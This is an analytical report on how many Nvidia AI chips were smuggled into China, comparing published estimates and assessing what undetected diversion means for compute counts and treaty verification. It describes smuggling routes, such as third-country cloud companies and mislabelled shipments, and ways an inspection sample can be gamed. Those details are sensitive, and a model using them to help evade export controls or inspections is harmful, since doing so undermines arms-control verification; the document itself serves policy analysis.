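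For example, suppose each model gives 300,000, 500,000 or 1.3 million with equal probability, so both medians are 500,000. Across the nine equally likely pairs of draws, the median average is 800,000, because a single high draw raises a pair's average to at least that much. Extremes also become rarer. An average of 300,000 requires both draws to be low, which happens one time in nine instead of one in three.

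The narrower interval is justified only if the two models' errors are largely independent. Five of the 12 cases on the diversion list also appear in Epoch AI's table of resale evidence. These five account for only about 9,200 H100e, but the full overlap could be larger. Gate of the Era reportedly sold Super Micro servers, so some of the same machines may have influenced both models. The same team also chose the ranges for both models, and may have set them too high in both or too low in both.

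If the two models always erred together, averaging them would give an interval of about 200,000 to 1.9 million H100e. The correct interval is probably somewhere between that and the published 290,000 to 1.6 million. A wider interval would weaken Epoch AI's statement that the total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000. The combined estimate supports that statement, but the diversion model alone gives roughly a one in five chance that the total is lower.

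### CNAS, ChinaTalk and the unit of counting

CNAS published its estimate in June 2025, before the Super Micro indictment and the reports of Megaspeed's missing chips. It concluded that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS had some rough evidence for a number of that size. One Chinese start-up founder thought the country had more than 100,000 H100s, and the unreliable stock figures in the online listings implied around 100,000.

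CNAS simulated two routes. In the first, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers and re-export them. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud company in a third country, buy large numbers of chips from server builders or the chip maker, and send some of them on to China. The allegations against Megaspeed, which the company denies, closely resemble the second route.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended this work into 2025. It puts the total at 452,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 193,500 to about 1.3 million. The article must have appeared in the six weeks between 19 March 2026, when the Super Micro case it discusses became public, and Epoch AI's own publication. Epoch AI's date of April 2025 for the article must therefore be a mistake.

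The three estimates are closer when counted in chips than when counted in H100e. The table gives the medians compiled by Epoch AI, except for ChinaTalk's 2024 figure, which comes from ChinaTalk's own article.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | uses CNAS | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100e | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
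| Both years, H100e | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 30 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 54 per cent higher in H100e. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips were Blackwells, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, while ChinaTalk assumes a larger share of H100s. The H100e total for CNAS's 2024 estimate of 140,000 chips also depends on the assumed mix. CNAS thought about a third of the chips were A100s, which makes the total 103,000 H100e. ChinaTalk assumed they were mostly H100s and H200s and counted them as 140,000 H100e.

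Epoch AI estimates that 466,000 chips have been smuggled to China, with computing capacity equivalent to 660,000 H100s (H100e). Quoting the H100e figure as a number of chips would overstate the count by about 40 per cent. Inspectors looking for machines need the number of chips, while H100e is the relevant unit for a treaty that limits computing capacity.

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's result and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method. A single case also raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30 per cent, from 240,000 H100e before the Super Micro news to 312,000 afterwards, although the indictment described events that had already happened.

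Two ChinaTalk writers separately estimated China's total AI computing capacity, including capacity rented abroad. One added up the sources of supply, the other worked backwards from what Chinese AI models need, and both arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100e. This agreement does little to confirm the smuggling estimate, because smuggled chips are only about a sixth of the total. Doubling the number of smuggled chips would raise the total to about 3.3 million, still well inside the article's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

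All three estimates count chips that entered China, including any that have since failed. They also largely leave out earlier smuggling. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee in April 2025 offers some support for that choice, since Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. But the allegations against ALX and Earthmade date back to 2022 and 2023, so the estimates may miss some chips.

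### Evidence that came after April 2026

The Earthmade indictment is a partial test of the estimate, because it appeared five months later and covers smuggling that Epoch AI's list did not include. The $300 million that prosecutors allege would buy about 8,500 H100s at the price of the 27-server order, which would make Earthmade the fourth-largest case if added to the list, just behind Aperia. At the $25,000 a chip that Epoch AI used for Aperia, Earthmade would be third.

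A case as large as Earthmade stayed out of public view for almost two years after the end of 2024, which is good evidence that Epoch AI was right to allow for undetected smuggling, but it doesn't show how much there was. At a detection rate of 25 per cent, the discounted allegations imply about 459,000 hidden H100e, of which Earthmade would be 2 per cent. At 80 per cent, they imply only 38,000, of which Earthmade would be 22 per cent. Finding one such case within five months is more likely if there are many others like it, but one case is too few to rule out a high detection rate.

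Some earlier smuggling may also be missing from the list. Allen notes that reporters from The Information interviewed people in eight H100 smuggling networks in mid-2024, each with evidence of more than $100 million in completed transactions. Epoch AI lists only three brokers with orders that large. At $50,000 a chip, the price in one of the reported orders, five more brokers with $100 million each in orders would add about 10,000 chips.

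Trade statistics are a more independent check because they don't depend on anyone catching a smuggler. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 analysis that found China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the Earthmade price, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 91,000 chips. Some of the servers may have had no AI chips, and customs offices can classify or value the same goods differently. But the estimate excludes any chips that China recorded as something other than servers, and any that came through Thailand, Taiwan or Hong Kong. The gap therefore makes the lowest part of CNAS's range hard to believe but is compatible with almost all of Epoch AI's range.

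A much larger allegation emerged in late 2026, when The Information reported that a network of companies linked to Alice Huang had helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. According to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, Reuters could not verify the report, which describes both physical shipments and capacity that Chinese customers rented in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* attributes $4.6 billion of the total to Megaspeed's imports and another $2 billion to its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix.

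The 240,000 figure therefore seems to include chips that never left Southeast Asia. If it covers all 136,000 of Megaspeed's imports, it includes the 86,000 chips that Nvidia catalogued at the company's sites. Excluding those leaves at most 154,000 that could have gone to China, assuming Nvidia's count was right. Adding the 240,000 to Epoch AI's total could count some chips twice, because that total already includes an allowance for Megaspeed.

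The report could even lower Epoch AI's estimate. Tom's Hardware describes the 240,000 chips as mostly H100s and H200s, whereas Epoch AI assumed that 80 per cent of Megaspeed's missing chips were B200s. If those 50,000 missing chips were nearly all H100s and H200s, they would equal about 50,000 H100e rather than 111,000, and the diversion model's median would fall by roughly 16 per cent. Megaspeed's import papers should list the chip models.

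### Nvidia's position

Nvidia has never published its own estimate. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence of any AI chip* (2025). He argued that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and is easy to track. However, most of the alleged shipments were of much smaller eight-chip servers, and Singapore had already charged Aperia's executives by then. A 72-chip rack of the kind he described later turned up in Shanghai. Such a rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

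By October 2026 Nvidia's position had changed slightly. A spokesperson said that "government and media have found insignificant diversion", according to The Business Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia chips were diverted to China, reversing denials*. On 1 December Huang told House members that he did not deny the reports of smuggling. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

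IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Changes Its Tune on China Chip Smuggling* reports that he denied in written testimony that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. He did not concede that any particular customer was responsible.

Whether "insignificant" was fair depends on the comparison. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI figure of 20 million H100e for all the AI chips that the leading designers have sold. The 282,000 H100e in alleged cases would be 1.4 per cent of that, which might look minor in a chip maker's accounts. But Epoch AI calculates that 282,000 H100e equals about a quarter of the capacity China bought legally or made itself. The spokesperson also referred only to what governments and reporters had found, which excludes undetected smuggling, the largest part of Epoch AI's estimate.

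Nvidia could reduce the uncertainty more than most outsiders could, because it knows how many chips of each model it sold to each server builder and cloud company. It could check whether the quantities in Epoch AI's list are realistic. The Straits Times reports that US officials believe the trade is worth billions of dollars, but that is too vague to test Epoch AI's estimate, because 466,000 chips would have cost about $16 billion at the Earthmade price and a quarter as many would have cost $4 billion.

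### Smuggling in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for 2026, and extrapolating from the 2025 figure would be risky. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase from 2024 to 2025 to changes in the export controls, and thinks the disruption of several large operations may since have reduced the flow. Its quarterly figures don't provide a reliable trend to extrapolate either, because it divided the 2024 total according to H100 production one quarter earlier. The steady rise within that year therefore comes from Nvidia's output, not from observed smuggling.

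Attempts have continued. Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers with advanced AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026 and another 30, worth about $12.2 million, on 15 October. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that officials linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five attempted operations, and that the shipment's papers described the servers as electric components.

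At eight chips each, the 102 servers would hold 816 chips, none of which should count toward China's total. Customs has not said what happened to the syndicate's other shipments. The Taiwan indictment alleges that another 74 servers reached China, at least 16 of them in January 2026. These cases are far too few to estimate the year's total. Earthmade's shipments stayed hidden for so long that prosecutors may not reveal some of the 2026 shipments until 2028 or later.

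## How quickly diversion makes a national count unreliable

Whether 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents make a count of China's chips unreliable depends on how many other chips China has, how fast both numbers grow, and what the count is for.

### The balance behind a count

Any country's national stock follows from four quantities:

national stock = recorded deliveries − recorded re-exports − retired chips + net unrecorded arrivals

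Recorded deliveries are the imported and domestically made chips that the records place in the country. Recorded re-exports are chips that left with accurate papers, and retired chips have failed or been scrapped. Net unrecorded arrivals are chips that entered without a true record, minus chips that left without one. An auditor can take deliveries and re-exports from shipment records but has to estimate retirements. Unrecorded arrivals are set to zero in a record-based count.

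If the allegation about Earthmade's 27 servers is true, the last term would be −216 for Malaysia and +216 for China. Such entries cancel out worldwide, apart from chips in transit, so smuggling can't change the world total, although secret production or a bad guess about retirements could.

Epoch AI can estimate the world total without knowing where any chip went. It works from earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and press reports, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. For example, it calculates that Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware and related services rose from $38.9 billion in the year to January 2024 to $102.3 billion in the following year. Nvidia earned the same revenue from a server whether it stayed in Malaysia or went on to China.

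An auditor could in principle find China's stock by subtracting a physical count of the chips in every other country from the world total, but would need the chip makers' exact sales ledgers because public estimates of that total are too rough. For the A100s that Nvidia shipped in February and March 2022, Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives a central estimate of 147,645 and a 90 per cent range of 113,423 to 191,482, or 23 per cent below to 30 per cent above the estimate. Errors for different models and quarters partly cancel when added together, but an error of only 5 per cent in a world total of 20 million H100e would still be 1 million H100e, more than the median estimate of everything smuggled to China.

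A given number of misplaced chips also causes a larger percentage error in countries with less recorded capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a count based on customs records in which 72 per cent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving 18 per cent for all other countries. Applied to 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, these shares give 14.4 million for the United States and 3.6 million for the other countries. If the records wrongly placed 660,000 H100e in those other countries, 18 per cent of their recorded capacity would be missing, compared with less than 5 per cent of the American total if the records had wrongly placed all of it in the United States. For Malaysia or Thailand alone, the percentage could be much higher than 18.

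### China at the end of 2025

Two comparisons in Epoch AI's smuggling report imply a figure for China's lawful stock, which the report does not state directly. The report says the 282,000 H100e in alleged cases equal roughly a quarter of the capacity that China bought legally or made at home, which implies a lawful stock of about 1.13 million H100e. It also says the median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total, which, read literally, implies a lawful stock of about 1.3 million. The two figures are compatible because both fractions are rounded.

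The table uses 1.13 million and shows what happens if an auditor leaves out the smuggled chips.

| Smuggled (H100e) | True stock (H100e) | Count too low by |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.42 million | 20% |
| 660,000 | 1.79 million | 37% |
| 1.6 million | 2.73 million | 59% |

With a lawful stock of 1.3 million, the errors would be 18, 34 and 55 per cent, so uncertainty about smuggling affects the error far more than the choice between the two stock figures. At the high end, China would have 2.4 times the recorded capacity.

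Smuggling appears to cause a smaller error for an inspector who only has to count chips than for one who has to measure capacity in H100e. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, according to Epoch AI, but their combined capacity was only about 220,000 H100e. Each H20 has about 15 per cent of an H100's capacity, so China imported roughly 1.5 million of them. The 466,000 smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would be at most 24 per cent of a Chinese total that included those H20s. The smuggled share is larger when measured by capacity because Nvidia deliberately made its lawful chips for China weak, while smugglers had an incentive to bring in powerful ones.

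Other published figures for China cover different things. ChinaTalk's total of roughly 2.8 million H100e includes capacity rented abroad. Applying the customs-based share of 10 per cent to the 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 gives 2 million, well above 1.13 million. The customs figures run to autumn 2026, which may explain part of the difference. They may also include some diverted servers, since China recorded far more servers arriving from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded leaving for China. A customs count based on the importing country's records can therefore be more accurate than one based on the exporter's, if the importer lets others see its records.

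### The chips China makes itself

The lawful stock of 1.13 million is itself an estimate, and smuggling cases provide no evidence about the large part of it that comes from Huawei, China's largest AI chip maker. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of lawful AI capacity in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. A Huawei chip that goes from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data centre never crosses a border, so no foreign exporter or customs office has a record of it.

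If half of the 1.13 million H100e were made in China and the estimate for that half were off by 25 per cent, the error would be about 140,000 H100e, almost half of Epoch AI's low estimate for smuggling. The error could go in either direction, because a factory's output includes chips that are defective or not yet installed, whereas leaving out smuggled chips always makes China's count too low. An auditor would need evidence from the factories. Gathering it would be a narrower task than tracing resellers, since fewer than 20 plants worldwide make cutting-edge AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart.

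The Federal Reserve (2026) compares countries' computing clusters, but its Chinese data cover only verified systems and are lower-bound estimates, partly because information about China's computing infrastructure is so opaque. It left China out of its chart of planned clusters.

### How much the uncertainty grew in a year

Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for smuggled capacity was 64,000 to 419,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 294,000 to 1.59 million a year later. The width of the range grew by a factor of 3.7, from 355,000 to about 1.3 million H100e. On average, it grew by 10,000 H100e every four days. That much capacity could exceed the draft treaty's limit on training in little more than a day.

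The uncertainty grew in absolute terms because smuggling grew, not because the evidence got worse. The top of the estimated range was 6.5 times the bottom in 2024 and 5.4 times in 2025, so the uncertainty shrank slightly relative to the quantity smuggled.

Much of that growth came from better chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of annual smuggling rose by two-thirds in number of chips, to 280,000 in 2025, but tripled in H100e. The average smuggled chip went from 0.9 to 1.7 H100e as dealers moved to the Blackwell generation. If smugglers again brought in 280,000 chips in a year, all B200s or B300s, those chips would add about 640,000 H100e.

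Researchers learn more about a given year as time passes. In June 2025 CNAS published its estimate for 2024, which Epoch AI converts to a range of 13,000 to 599,000 H100e. Ten months later, Epoch AI's own range for 2024 was about 230,000 H100e narrower. Only part of that narrowing came from new evidence, and some came from averaging two models. Smuggling in 2025 widened the total range by about 940,000 H100e, four times the entire narrowing for 2024.

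### Three illustrations for the end of 2027

Nobody can say how much compute smugglers will have moved by the end of 2027, but simple assumptions show how sensitive a national count is to smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled in 2025 was 480,000 H100e, with a range of 189,000 to 1.29 million. In the illustrations, smugglers move half that median, the same amount or twice as much in both 2026 and 2027.

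If 660,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, the total two years later would be about 1.1 million at 240,000 a year, 1.6 million at 480,000 and 2.6 million at 960,000. The starting point is also uncertain. If it was 294,000 and smuggling slowed to 240,000 a year, the total would be under 800,000. If it was 1.59 million and smuggling doubled to 960,000 a year, the total would be 3.5 million.

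The percentage error in China's count also depends on the size of its lawful stock. Every smuggled chip would increase the error if that stock did not grow, but the error could fall despite continued smuggling if the stock grew quickly enough. For the error to stay at 37 per cent, the lawful stock would have to grow by about 31 per cent a year in the slowest smuggling illustration, 57 per cent in the middle one and 98 per cent in the fastest.

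The world stock is growing faster than any of these rates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock, measured in H100e, tripled in 2025. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate, the world stock would grow almost sevenfold, from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to nearly 140 million at the end of 2027.

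China is unlikely to match that pace. Months after the US government approved H200 sales to China, the chips had not reached customers there, so China's growth depends largely on domestic factories. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory chips the share could be around 1 per cent by 2028.

These percentages can be converted roughly into H100e. If the world stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, about 13 million was new that year. If annual additions then grew 2.5 times, they would reach about 33 million in 2026. If Nvidia made 60 per cent of those, 4 per cent of its output would be 800,000 H100e. With the same growth in 2027, Huawei would add about 1 million at 2 per cent of Nvidia's output. Adding both amounts to 1.13 million gives a lawful stock of about 2.9 million. That may be too high,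 because 4 per cent is an upper limit, or too low, because it leaves out other Chinese chip makers and any lawful imports.

The table shows how far a count without smuggled chips would fall short at the end of 2027.

| Smuggled each year (H100e) | Lawful stock stays at 1.13 million | Lawful stock reaches 2.9 million | Lawful stock grows with the world's, to 7.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
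| 480,000 | 59% | 36% | 17% |
| 960,000 | 70% | 47% | 25% |

If the lawful stock reached 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2027 and smuggling continued at its 2025 rate, the percentage error would be about the same as at the end of 2025, but the number of hidden H100e would be two and a half times as large. If a crackdown halved the flow, the percentage error would fall noticeably, but the count would still miss 1.1 million H100e, up from 660,000 at the end of 2025.

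### Retired chips

Retirement can reduce an error only when the diverted chips stop working, and most of them are still new. Worldwide, old chips add little to total capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the total even if chips lasted for ever. With sales growing 2.5 times a year, those two years would account for 84 per cent, and everything older than five years for only 1 per cent. The 147,645 A100s from early 2022 are equivalent to about 46,600 H100e, or 0.2 per cent of 20 million H100e.

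An auditor could therefore make large mistakes about which A100s have been scrapped without much effect on an estimate of the world's capacity. Old chips make up a larger share of capacity in China, where supply has grown more slowly and A100 prices have risen enough that owners keep the chips. But nearly all the chips in the smuggling estimates arrived in 2024 or later, so few of them are likely to have reached the end of their useful lives by 2027.

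There is little public evidence on how long AI chips last. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that the chips OpenAI rents stay in its fleet for several years, because OpenAI mostly uses long-term contracts. But a contract shows how long a customer expects to use a chip, and the chip's owner can keep using it after the contract ends.

Lawful chips would fail too. If a fifth of each kind in China at the end of 2025 failed over the next two years, the lawful stock would fall to 904,000 H100e and the smuggled stock to 528,000. The count would still be 37 per cent too low, provided the auditor had subtracted the right number of failed lawful chips. If smuggled chips failed at twice that rate because they lacked Nvidia's support, the error would fall to about 30 per cent. Shenzhen's repair shops make such a large difference in failure rates less likely.

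Chips wrongly recorded in a transit country are not there to fail, so an auditor has to assume when to retire them from its count. Suppose an H100 is recorded in Malaysia but went to China in 2024, which makes Malaysia's count one chip too high and China's one too low. An auditor who assumes a five-year life will drop the chip from Malaysia's count in 2029, which removes Malaysia's error without any investigation. If the chip runs for seven years, China's error will last until 2031.

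A treaty would make future retirements easier to count. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, which would also prevent owners from repairing the chips for use at unmonitored sites. Aarne and Petrie propose that owners send failed devices with built-in secure processors to a trusted facility for destruction. Neither measure would account for a smuggled chip whose owner kept it hidden.

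### What later disclosure can take off the error

New prosecutions and press reports also reduce the error in the count, but only for shipments made some time ago. While smuggling continues, new undetected shipments keep replacing the ones that are discovered.

This backlog is roughly the yearly flow multiplied by the average delay before disclosure. The median delay in the known cases is 11 months. If smugglers moved 480,000 H100e a year and every shipment became public after that long, about 440,000 H100e would be hidden at any time. With an average delay of two years, the figure would be 960,000. Both figures assume that every shipment eventually comes to light, which no estimate of the detection rate supports. To reduce the backlog, authorities have to slow the smuggling, find it sooner or share what they already know.

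The smuggling allegations that Epoch AI had collected by April 2026, which covered 282,000 H100e, show what disclosure might achieve at best. If all of those chips reached China and the true smuggled total was 660,000 H100e, adding them to the count would leave 378,000 hidden, and the count would be 21 per cent too low instead of 37. If the true smuggled total was 1.6 million, the count would still be 48 per cent too low. Adding all 282,000 might also include chips that never reached China.

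A more careful auditor would add to the count only batches whose chip model, quantity and arrival in China are known. These total about 3,500 H100e, so adding them would reduce an error of 660,000 H100e by about 0.5 per cent.

### The error that a comparison or a cap can bear

A government that only wants to know which country has more AI chips can still use a count with an error of 59 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71 per cent of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100e. Even with the highest smuggling estimate, China had only 2.7 million. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that smuggling adds up to the millions of chips Chinese companies would need to significantly close the gap with these five.

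A cap on national stocks would need better records. If China had agreed to hold no more than 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, its lawful stock of 1.13 million would have been safely within the cap. Adding the low or median estimate of smuggled chips would bring the total to 1.42 or 1.79 million, still under the cap, but adding the high estimate would put it more than a third over. An auditor could report that China had probably complied but could not prove it, and the United States would have to decide whether to accept that level of certainty.

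The negotiators could leave a margin by setting the cap well below the level they feared, or by counting an agreed estimate of smuggled chips toward the cap. Either would give the country being counted a reason to object. China could argue that American guesses were reducing the number of chips it was allowed, particularly if it denied that its government was involved in the smuggling.

### The error that a limit on training can bear

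An agreement that limits training has much less room for error, because a small part of a country's stock may be enough to break it. In practice, a training run uses only part of an H100's peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, say 40 per cent. A run on 100,000 H100s for 90 days would therefore perform:

989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 100,000 × 7.776 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

This estimate is more cautious than the draft treaty's arithmetic, which would give about 7.7 × 10^26 operations. Both figures are far above the training runs that Scher and colleagues use for comparison. They put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 operations and gpt-oss-120B, whose weights OpenAI released that August, at about 5 × 10^24. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s could do as much work as 77 runs the size of DeepSeek-R1's. Developers have probably used far more computation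 for the largest models since those two were released, so 100,000 H100s may not be enough to train a model that matches the best of late 2026.

It is also about 300 times the limit of 10^24 in the draft treaty. The next table shows how many hidden H100e would be needed to reach a given limit in 90 days. Only the 10^24 limit comes from the draft, and the others show how much a more permissive agreement would help.

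| Limit for one training run (operations) | H100e that reach it in 90 days | Share of a Chinese stock of 1.79 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | about 325 | 0.02% |
| 10^25 | about 3,250 | 0.2% |
| 10^26 | about 32,500 | 1.8% |
| 10^27 | about 325,000 | 18% |

Raising the limit a thousandfold, to 10^27, would still not make the records accurate enough, because by the median estimate they are 37 per cent too low. The 90-day assumption also favours the auditor, since a violator willing to wait a year would need only a quarter as many chips.

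Scher and Thiergart suggest a different standard, that verification should make violations many times more difficult, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. Suppose a country with 1.79 million H100e could use only its hidden chips for such a run. If it had hidden 660,000 H100e, the run would take 2.7 times as long as it would on the whole stock. To make it take 100 times as long, inspectors would have to leave fewer than 18,000 H100e, or 1 per cent of the stock, unaccounted for. Even the lowest smuggling estimate is 16 times that limit.

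The draft treaty lets clusters of up to 16 H100e stay outside monitored facilities. A cluster of that size would need two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but only a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, above which the draft requires developers to get approval and accept monitoring. The draft can therefore tolerate many small hidden clusters as long as nobody combines them.

### Whether anyone could pool the hidden chips

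These calculations treat all the hidden chips as one machine, but most are probably in lots of hundreds or thousands, with many different owners. If 660,000 H100e were in lots of 2,400, somebody would have to gather or connect 275 lots. A private company that wanted to break a treaty would have to find the owners, buy their servers without attracting attention and provide the power to run them.

A government could do better by ordering owners to hand over their servers, and it could use Chinese sales contracts to find many of them. It would not have to move all the servers to one place. Scher and Thiergart consider a training run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres, each with 5,000. They argue that if the split raised costs by 30 per cent, a state determined to violate the agreement could easily afford it. In the example above, a 30 per cent increase would mean running the same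 chips for 117 days instead of 90.

A site with 5,000 H100s draws only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably too little for inspectors to notice, and they cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts. Google has already trained models across several data centres, but it used very fast connections that a collection of universities and small server rooms would lack. A country could realistically break an agreement using twenty well-equipped sites, but not using thousands of offices with four chips each.

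Scattering the chips therefore reduces the danger, but not enough to make the present error tolerable. If a government could gather only 1 per cent of 660,000 H100e, those 6,600 could still perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, 20 times the draft's limit. An auditor would have to show that more than 99.9 per cent of the scattered chips would stay out of any shared training run to argue that they are harmless.

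### Whether the tolerable error shrinks over time

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that efficiency improves about threefold a year. In their example, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. At that pace, a hidden cluster could train the same model in 2027 with a ninth of the capacity it needed in 2025. In the middle smuggling illustration, the hidden stock also grows two and a half times, which would make it about 22 times as useful for reaching a fixed capability.

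Aarne and Petrie are less worried by this argument. The same improvements also help developers with far more chips, who would stay ahead and could use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. An agreement could then focus on the frontier as it moves, without having to keep everyone below a fixed level. The hidden share of the world's capacity would be the important figure, and it may well fall. Smuggled chips were roughly 3 per cent of the world stock at the end of 2025. If smugglers moved 480,000 H100e a year while world sales kept growing at their recent pace, that share would fall to 1.2 per cent by the end of 2027.

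Even so, Epoch AI compares that 3 per cent with everything that xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. A hidden project would have had to gather all the chips in that 3 per cent to match xAI, but a fraction of them could have supported a serious effort.

The argument about relative capacity also depends on what the agreement allows. If monitored developers may keep training larger models, the capacity of hidden chips has to be measured against a rapidly growing stock. The draft treaty would cap those developers' training runs at 10^24 operations. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, which should slow the efficiency gains that make hidden chips more useful. But once the large clusters had stopped, 325 hidden H100s running for slightly more than 90 days could train a model with more compute than any new model the treaty permitted.

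## Finding diverted chips again and stopping further diversion

Investigators could reduce the error in a national count by locating chips that smugglers have already moved, and governments could slow the growth of that error by tracking new chips from the day they leave the factory. Locating smuggled chips is much harder than tracking new ones, because most smuggled chips have no working way to report their location and their owners have little reason to disclose it.

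### Leads from court cases

A list of serial numbers is the most useful thing in a court file for finding chips from known cases. In the Super Micro case, inspectors could combine the builder's factory records with the defendants' messages to learn which machines to look for and perhaps which city each one went to.

However, a cooperating smuggler usually knows who bought a server next, not where it is running two years later. Chinese owners can legally resell their servers, so each list becomes less accurate over time.

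### Power and heat

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, which a thermal camera can detect. Scher and Thiergart's figures imply about 1.2 kilowatts for each H100, so a smuggled lot of 2,400 would draw about 2.9 megawatts, too little to stand out. A larger site would be easier to spot, but its heat would not show whether it held smuggled H100s, lawful H20s or Huawei chips.

Power readings are more useful in a transit country, where the records give an address and a number of chips to check the readings against. If a Malaysian company declared 10,000 H100s in operation, its site should draw about 12 megawatts when busy. A meter that never rose above 7.5 megawatts would suggest that the site had only about 6,250 chips. Idle or boxed chips could also explain the low reading, so it would justify visiting the site but not changing the recorded number.

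Malaysia may soon collect the figures for this comparison. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), an article on a minor news site, the country's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

### Repairs, warranties and software

A manufacturer might learn where a diverted chip is from a repair request, but Nvidia does not service smuggled products, and owners can use the repair shops in Shenzhen. Warranty records helped with the rack in Shanghai, but only because a loan document had already given reporters its serial number and address.

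Software updates have the same problem, since the owner decides whether to install a program that reports to Nvidia. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wants to remove that choice. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), he plans to propose a law in 2027 requiring each advanced processor to verify a licence before it connected. That could force owners of future chips to stay in contact with the licence issuer. Chips already in China would presumably keep running on their current software.

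### Whether a census would find most of them

Aarne and Petrie expect a census to leave only a marginal amount of computing capacity unaccounted for, but Avellar and Grunewald think diverted compute "cannot be easily tracked or reclaimed". They disagree largely about who would be looking. Aarne and Petrie imagine governments and chip makers working through a small number of large owners, while Avellar and Grunewald write about a US agency trying to enforce its rules abroad.

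The Chinese government could probably find far more of the smuggled chips than BIS could, because it has access to Chinese sales contracts. If a treaty promised not to punish owners for declaring smuggled chips, they would also have much less reason to keep the chips off their books.

But the census would have to be very thorough. If it found 90 per cent of 660,000 smuggled H100e, the remaining 66,000 could still perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, 200 times the draft treaty's limit. It would have to find more than 97 per cent to leave fewer than 18,000, the amount that would make a prohibited training run take 100 times as long.

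Foreign governments would also struggle to tell whether a declaration of smuggled chips was complete. Epoch AI's estimates of the smuggled total range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. If Chinese owners declared 500,000 H100e, that could be all of them, or more than a million could remain hidden.

A census could therefore do what Aarne and Petrie expect if governments took part in good faith, but it could not prove their good faith to a suspicious rival. Avellar and Grunewald's view is the safer assumption for a count that has to work without China's help.

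### What a random serial check can prove

Inspectors do not need to look at every chip to discover that many are missing. Suppose a share *m* of the chips on a company's list is absent. A randomly chosen chip will be present with probability 1 − *m*, so if inspectors check *n* chips chosen independently, the probability that they find all of them and miss the problem is:

(1 − *m*)^*n*

If the 50,000 chips that Nvidia did not catalogue at Megaspeed were absent, *m* would be about 0.37. The probability that ten checks would all succeed would then be 0.63^10, or about 1 per cent. Detecting smaller losses requires many more checks.

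| Share of listed chips absent | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one gap | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 7 | 10 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula only works if the inspectors choose the sample. If the company picks which hall they see, it can show them ten chips from the 63 per cent that remain, and the check will never reveal that the others are missing. Checking ten chips in one server tells inspectors little more than checking one, because smugglers usually move whole servers.

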